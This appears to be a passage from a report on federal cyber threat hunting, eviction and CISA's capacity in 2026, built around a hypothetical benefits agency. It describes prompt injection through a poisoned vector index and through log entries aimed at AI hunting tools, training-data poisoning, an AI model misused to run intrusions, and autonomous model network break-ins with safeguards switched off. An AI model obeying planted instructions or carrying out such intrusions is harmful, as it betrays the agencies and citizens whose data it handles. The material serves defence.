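| FBI | Identify the attacker, gather evidence and disrupt the attacker's equipment | Often needs a court's permission |
| NSA | Support the defence of national security systems and supply intelligence on foreign attackers | Does not run civilian agencies' defences |
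| Cloud provider | Search its own logs, and replace its own keys and machines | Works for many customers, under contract |

CISA's power to hunt without notice is useful when an intruder may be reading the agency's email, because a message announcing the hunt would warn the intruder.

In its new cyber strategy, published in September 2026, the FBI promises to share intelligence quickly and respond swiftly after incidents. The strategy also covers tools for remotely watching and disrupting attackers with court or other lawful authorization (Starks, 2026, *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*). Investigators may want to watch an intruder for longer than the victim does, because each day can reveal more about who is responsible. The agency head must still protect the claims records in the meantime, so investigators and the agency head need to agree on what would end the monitoring.

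These roles may change. In November 2026, the White House said it was reorganizing its cyber operations and policy structure after a leadership shake-up, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026).

### ATT&CK and ATLAS

A hunt starts with a guess about what an intruder might be doing. Many teams take their guesses from ATT&CK, a free catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the nonprofit MITRE compiles from reports of real intrusions. It groups "techniques", the methods attackers use, under "tactics", the aims those methods serve. MITRE's ATLAS does the same for attacks on AI systems. The last column applies a few techniques from the two catalogues to the benefits agency.

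| Aim | Technique in ATT&CK | Technique in ATLAS | Where the agency could look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get harmful instructions carried out | User Execution: someone opens a malicious file | LLM Prompt Injection | Tool calls that follow the reading of an uploaded document |
| Keep access | Valid Accounts: the intruder uses real credentials | Poison Training Data | Sign-ins at odd hours, and bulk changes to labels |
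| Take data out | Exfiltration Over Web Service | Exfiltration via AI Inference API: drawing data out through a model's answers | Large uploads, and long runs of similar queries |

An agency needs both catalogues because an intruder can combine techniques from each, for example by using a clerk's real password to change training labels. ATLAS includes researchers' demonstrations as well as real attacks, so an entry doesn't prove that anyone has used the technique against a government.

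Searching for attackers' behavior works better than searching for particular tools. An attacker can alter a malicious program in minutes so its fingerprint no longer matches a list, but will still need to get credentials. CISA (2024) drew this lesson from an exercise at a federal civilian agency, in which a CISA team copied the methods of sophisticated attackers and measured how long they could remain on the network. The agency's "known-bad" approach to detection made unfamiliar methods harder to notice. The agency also failed to collect, keep and analyze its logs effectively, and its separate teams and bureaucratic procedures hindered its defenders.

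### A hunt at the benefits agency

An intruder who had taken over the backup account could read the classifier's weights without triggering the agency's alert on such reads, so the account is a good place to look for intruders.

1. **Hypothesis.** An intruder is using the backup account to copy the weights during the nightly run.
2. **Expected traces.** The copy has to leave the network, so the backup server should have connected to an address it doesn't normally use.
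3. **Search.** Analysts go through six months of connection records. On 11 nights, the server sent data to an unfamiliar address soon after the backup finished.
4. **Innocent explanations.** They check whether the address belongs to a supplier's update service. It doesn't.
5. **Scope.** They trace every machine, account and token that the backup account touched, then search other systems for the same pattern.
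6. **Preparation.** Staff save memory and disks as evidence. They plan by phone, because the intruder may be able to read their messages.
7. **Eviction.** In one night, they cut the intruder's connections, disable the stolen accounts, cancel tokens, replace keys and rebuild the affected machines from clean copies.
8. **Watching.** They turn the search into a permanent alert and look for signs of a return.

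If the search at step 3 had found nothing and the connection records were complete, the agency could have moved on to another hypothesis. If half the records were missing, the agency would at least have found a gap in its logging.

Determining the scope usually decides whether the eviction works. Suppose the intruder has set up *k* ways back in and staff have a chance *q* of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding them all is

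*q*ᵏ

If an intruder has five ways back in and defenders have an independent 90% chance of finding each, the chance of removing the intruder completely is only 59%, so the intruder would keep some access in about two cases out of five. Raising the chance of finding each to 98% raises the chance of complete removal to 90%.

Searching for an intruder's other ways in before closing any of them takes time, during which the intruder may steal more. But closing one account immediately may only warn the intruder to switch to another. The right choice depends on how long the intruder has been inside. If staff catch a break-in within minutes, they should isolate the machine at once, because the intruder has had little time to prepare other ways in. If the break-in is months old, finding the rest first usually makes sense, unless the intruder is destroying or copying something critical. The benefits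 agency could take a middle course by cutting the claims store's outgoing connections and presenting the outage as routine maintenance.

Changing passwords isn't enough to remove an intruder, because a sign-in token can keep working until it expires or someone cancels it. On a Windows network, an intruder who steals the secret of the central krbtgt account can forge sign-in tickets for any user. Staff have to reset that account's password twice, because after one reset the network still accepts tickets based on the previous password.

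On an AI platform, staff should also compare the model's weights with the approved fingerprint and review every change to the training data since the intruder's earliest known access. If they can't vouch for those records, they should retrain from an older copy. They also need to replace the agents' keys and check the agents' standing instructions and connected tools.

The vector index is easy to overlook when removing an intruder. An intruder could leave a document there with instructions for the assistant, and changing passwords and rebuilding machines would not remove it. Weeks later, an examiner's routine request could cause the assistant to retrieve the document and follow the instructions. Rebuilding the index from unaltered originals removes documents that the intruder inserted directly, but not those that arrived as ordinary uploads.

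### How zero trust narrows movement

If an agency guards only the edge of its network, an intruder who gets inside can move around fairly freely. Under a zero-trust design, each system checks who is making a request, from which device, and whether that person may do what they are asking, even when the request comes from inside the network. In January 2022, OMB told civilian agencies to meet a set of zero-trust goals by the end of September 2024.

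Suppose an intruder takes over a clerk's computer at the benefits agency. On an open internal network, the intruder could try to connect to all 40 of the system's machines and look for a weak one. Under zero trust, the computer can reach only the applications the clerk uses. To reach the training server, the intruder would need an account with permission to use it, an approved device and a second proof of identity. Stealing each of these takes effort and may leave a trace for hunters to find.

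The design depends on the system that issues identities. An intruder who can forge a valid identity passes every check, and the logs record a normal sign-in. Two of the most damaging intrusions into federal systems worked this way.

### What earlier intrusions taught

In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in updates to the network management software SolarWinds Orion. About 18,000 customers installed a tainted update, and the intruders selected a small number of them for further intrusion, including nine federal agencies. In some networks, they stole the key that signs identity tokens and used it to forge tokens for any user they chose. The campaign went unnoticed for months until FireEye, a security company, investigated a breach of its own network. The agencies had followed normal security advice by installing updates from a trusted supplier. Removing the tainted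 update did not stop intruders who already had the signing key from forging more tokens.

In 2023, intruders whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to gain access to email at about two dozen organizations. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The department's staff discovered the theft because they had written an alert for unusual mailbox access and had paid for the detailed logs it needed, while many agencies at the time had neither. The department could not have evicted the intruders by itself, because only Microsoft could cancel the key. A federal review board concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft still didn't know how the intruders had obtained the key.

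The benefits agency's short-lived agent tokens also depend on a signing key, which belongs in dedicated hardware that can sign tokens without releasing the key.

In February 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, learned that an intruder had been using an administrator's account to open its employees' mailboxes. The first access was reportedly in mid-2023, about 20 months earlier. An agency that kept logs only for OMB's minimum period would have lost the record of the break-in long before it began looking.

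In October 2025, the technology supplier F5 disclosed that state-backed intruders had kept long-term access to its network. They stole source code and details of undisclosed flaws in BIG-IP, its product for managing network traffic, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Cyber Threat Snapshot* (2025). CISA ordered federal agencies to act. An intruder with those details could attack flaws that no customer knew about, so the known-exploited list would not have helped until someone noticed the attacks.

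### The federal intrusions of 2026

The FBI opened an inquiry on 17 February 2026 into abnormal activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance, and later classified the breach as a major incident (Bloomberg, *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'*, 2026). Analysts had noticed something unusual in the logs, according to IBTimes UK's *Chinese Cyberattack on FBI Systems Reveals Sensitive Surveillance Processes in Ongoing Investigations*. The bureau told The Hill that the intruder had gained access through a third party. Several outlets reported that the suspects were China-linked hackers.

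The network was unclassified, but it held call records and personal details of people under investigation. A foreign spy service could use this data to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching. Prompt logs could be valuable for the same reason, since an investigator's questions to an AI assistant reveal whom the investigator suspects.

In the summer, intruders reached an unclassified network at the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA. The network was helping to support the World Cup (DiMolfetta, 2026, *House Homeland committee seeks briefing on DHS network hack*). The Government Accountability Office began a review and was expected to find that the department had told Congress late about this and other incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents*).

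Several more cases became public within a week in November:

- The Department of Agriculture took systems offline after its own operations center found an intrusion, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *USDA grapples with security breach as IT staff take multiple systems offline*.
- The FBI began investigating an apparent hack of the National Crime Information Center, a database of fugitives, missing persons and criminal histories that police across the country use. An unnamed source confirmed this in ABC News' *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026).
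- Intruders breached an unclassified system of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A source said that the disruption was over and had not affected classified systems (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*).
- The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network took systems offline and extended banks' reporting deadlines, but did not disclose what the attackers might have seen (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Treasury's financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack*).

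None of these cases, from SolarWinds onwards, is publicly known to have involved a federal AI platform. No agency has announced that an intruder stole its model weights, read its prompt logs or altered one of its models. This is weak evidence that such intrusions haven't happened, because the agencies have disclosed little about the November cases and few of them have logged their AI systems for long.

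Intruders have reached the kind of data repositories that agencies might use to train models. In *Cyberattacks disrupt US Government systems as FBI probes suspected breach*, Stevenson (2026) reported a former FBI official's warning that attackers could threaten the accuracy of the crime database as well as its secrecy. A false warrant could endanger someone at a traffic stop. Any model trained on the altered records would also need retraining.

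### Two CISA red-team exercises

On 25 August 2026, CISA published a comparison of two simulated attacks that its staff had carried out on organizations that volunteered. CISA did not name either organization. Organization A is in the government sector, which includes state and local bodies as well as federal ones, and Organization B supplies or treats water.

The red team used similar methods on both organizations. The details in the table below come from *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) and *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026).

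| | Organization A (government) | Organization B (water) |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Phishing emails from an internal address, sent through a web application that still had its default password | Phishing emails that persuaded three people to click on a link |
| First response | None | Staff isolated the three machines after 2, 10 and 20 minutes |
| Next stage | The team reached every business system it had targeted | The team had to ask insiders for access in order to continue |
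| Later detection | None | Staff isolated a machine on the way to the water equipment's network |
| Cloud | The team read email, including the security staff's | The team gained access to every employee's mailbox |

Organization A's detection tools produced alerts about the red team, but these had low or medium severity and appeared among thousands of false alarms that often ranked higher. Staff investigated one set of real alerts but marked them as false because they couldn't work out who owned the system or what it did. The organization had several operations centers with different tools and no shared view, and its analysts had no written rules for escalating problems to senior staff. The red team read the analysts' email and recorded their screens to confirm that nobody was responding to the intrusion.

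Organization B's staff investigated each alert, worked with the engineers and rebuilt the machines before returning them. CISA attributes much of the difference to these practices, and to alerts that staff had adjusted so that normal business did not trigger them. Two organizations are too few to prove this, but CISA had also criticized separate teams and bureaucracy in its exercise at the civilian agency two years earlier.

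The verdict that the water organization "passed" is generous. After insiders let the team back in, the team found a password in a readable file, took control of the network's central accounts and re-enabled a dormant account that owned a powerful email application. Organization B's staff noticed suspicious activity in the cloud only after the team was inside. Neither organization had a procedure for cancelling stolen tokens, so either might have struggled to remove a real intruder.

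Both also lacked rules on when and from where software accounts could sign in to the cloud. Microsoft sells this feature as Conditional Access for workload identities. Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026) reports that CISA's red team has never seen an organization use it during an assessment.

AI agents also sign in with software accounts. An assistant that can search everyone's email needs much the same permission as the application the red team took over, so adding agents without such rules gives intruders more accounts to try.

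### Intrusions that use AI agents

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude model against about 30 organizations, including government agencies. The company estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for only a few decisions. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and some of the passwords Claude reported finding didn't work.

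A year later, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" incidents at civilian agencies and elsewhere involving AI attack platforms such as Artex and Cairn (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). These platforms use AI agents to automate stages of an attack. CISA would not tell Greig how many agencies were affected, and its description does not make clear how much of each intrusion the AI agents carried out.

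Bosch (2026) reported in *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* that US officials believe intruders used Artex against the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture, and suspect China-linked hackers. As of late November, nobody had publicly established a link between the FBI and Agriculture cases. A shared tool is modest evidence of a shared attacker, since different groups can use the same platform.

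The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two newer OpenAI models, working without human help, broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The network had stronger security controls than an earlier one that a model first beat in April, and the institute had not deliberately planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

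GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). If its true success rate were only 78%, it would still have about a 5% chance of winning 12 times in a row, so the result points to a high rate on this network. The conditions favoured the attacker, however:

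- The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- No security team was watching the network.
- A setup error gave the model a head start.

The missing security team matters most for an agency. Organization B's staff isolated the first machines within 20 minutes, and a five-hour attack leaves time for that. But Organization A's staff would probably have missed even an attack that lasted five months. Because the attack costs little, an attacker could also try many agencies at once and persist with the ones that don't respond. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience.

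In September, Jason Bilnoski, a senior official in the FBI's cyber division, gave Starks a calmer assessment. He said that attackers using AI still exploit basic lapses, and that the defences that would have stopped past attacks will stop those of the next 18 months. His view is based on real investigations, which are stronger evidence of what attackers do now than a simulation is. The British test is better evidence of what they may soon be able to do, and it suggests that good controls won't be enough on an unmonitored network.

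### AI tools for defenders

After Executive Order 14409, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, promised federal partners access to "some specific artificial intelligence platform" within days, according to IANS's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026). In his quoted remarks, he did not name the platform or explain what agencies could do with it. The FBI plans to use AI to sort large data sets, analyze malicious software and decide which victims to notify first.

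A hunting team could use such a tool to test one hypothesis across hundreds of systems in an afternoon. Its error rate determines whether it reduces false alarms. Suppose a tool reviews a million log entries a day, ten of which come from an intruder. If it catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless entry in 1,000, staff get about 1,009 alarms a day, of which fewer than 1% are real. Organization A already had that problem. An AI tool might have ranked its alerts better, but the analysts would still have lacked the authority to isolate a machine.

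AI hunting tools also read text that intruders write, such as file names and the contents of emails. An intruder could plant a prompt injection in a log entry to cause the tool to report malicious activity as normal. Agencies therefore have good reason to let a hunting tool read logs but not delete them, close alerts or change accounts.

### CISA's capacity

Hunting takes experienced people, and CISA has lost many of them. It was down a third of its staff and still had no confirmed director in late November, according to YAC News' *CIA and ODNI system hacked after FBI and USDA breaches* (2026). President Trump had nominated Michael LoSapio, security chief at the software company Palantir, to the post earlier that month. Lisa Perdelwitz, an adviser at IANS, doubts that CISA has the capacity to build programs that are effective in practice "rather than simply administratively complete".

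CISA was also missing from public plans for the White House's AI task force, which President Trump announced in October. The task force is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, civil society groups and critical infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Experts warned that it could have trouble working with those operators without CISA (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

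The government argues that a smaller agency can do well if it concentrates on what matters most. Andersen argued that an agency without priorities protects nothing properly, according to PYMNTS's *CISA Shifts Focus to Risk Management Amid AI Surge and Hiring Push* (2026). CISA is hiring again, and in 2026 it issued its patching directive and its logging architecture on time. Last year, after reports that contractors on its red team had left, CISA denied that it had laid off the team. It has since published the August comparison.

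This record shows that CISA can still write rules and run exercises. It offers much less evidence on whether CISA could hunt on several agencies' networks at once, as the November intrusions may have required, and no public figures show how many hunts it can staff. CISA's loss of staff is therefore a more serious concern than its absence from the task force, which did not take away its legal authority over civilian networks. A large department with its own hunters can manage if CISA is slow to arrive. The benefits agency probably has no such team, so it should arrange outside help and practise an eviction before an intrusion occurs.
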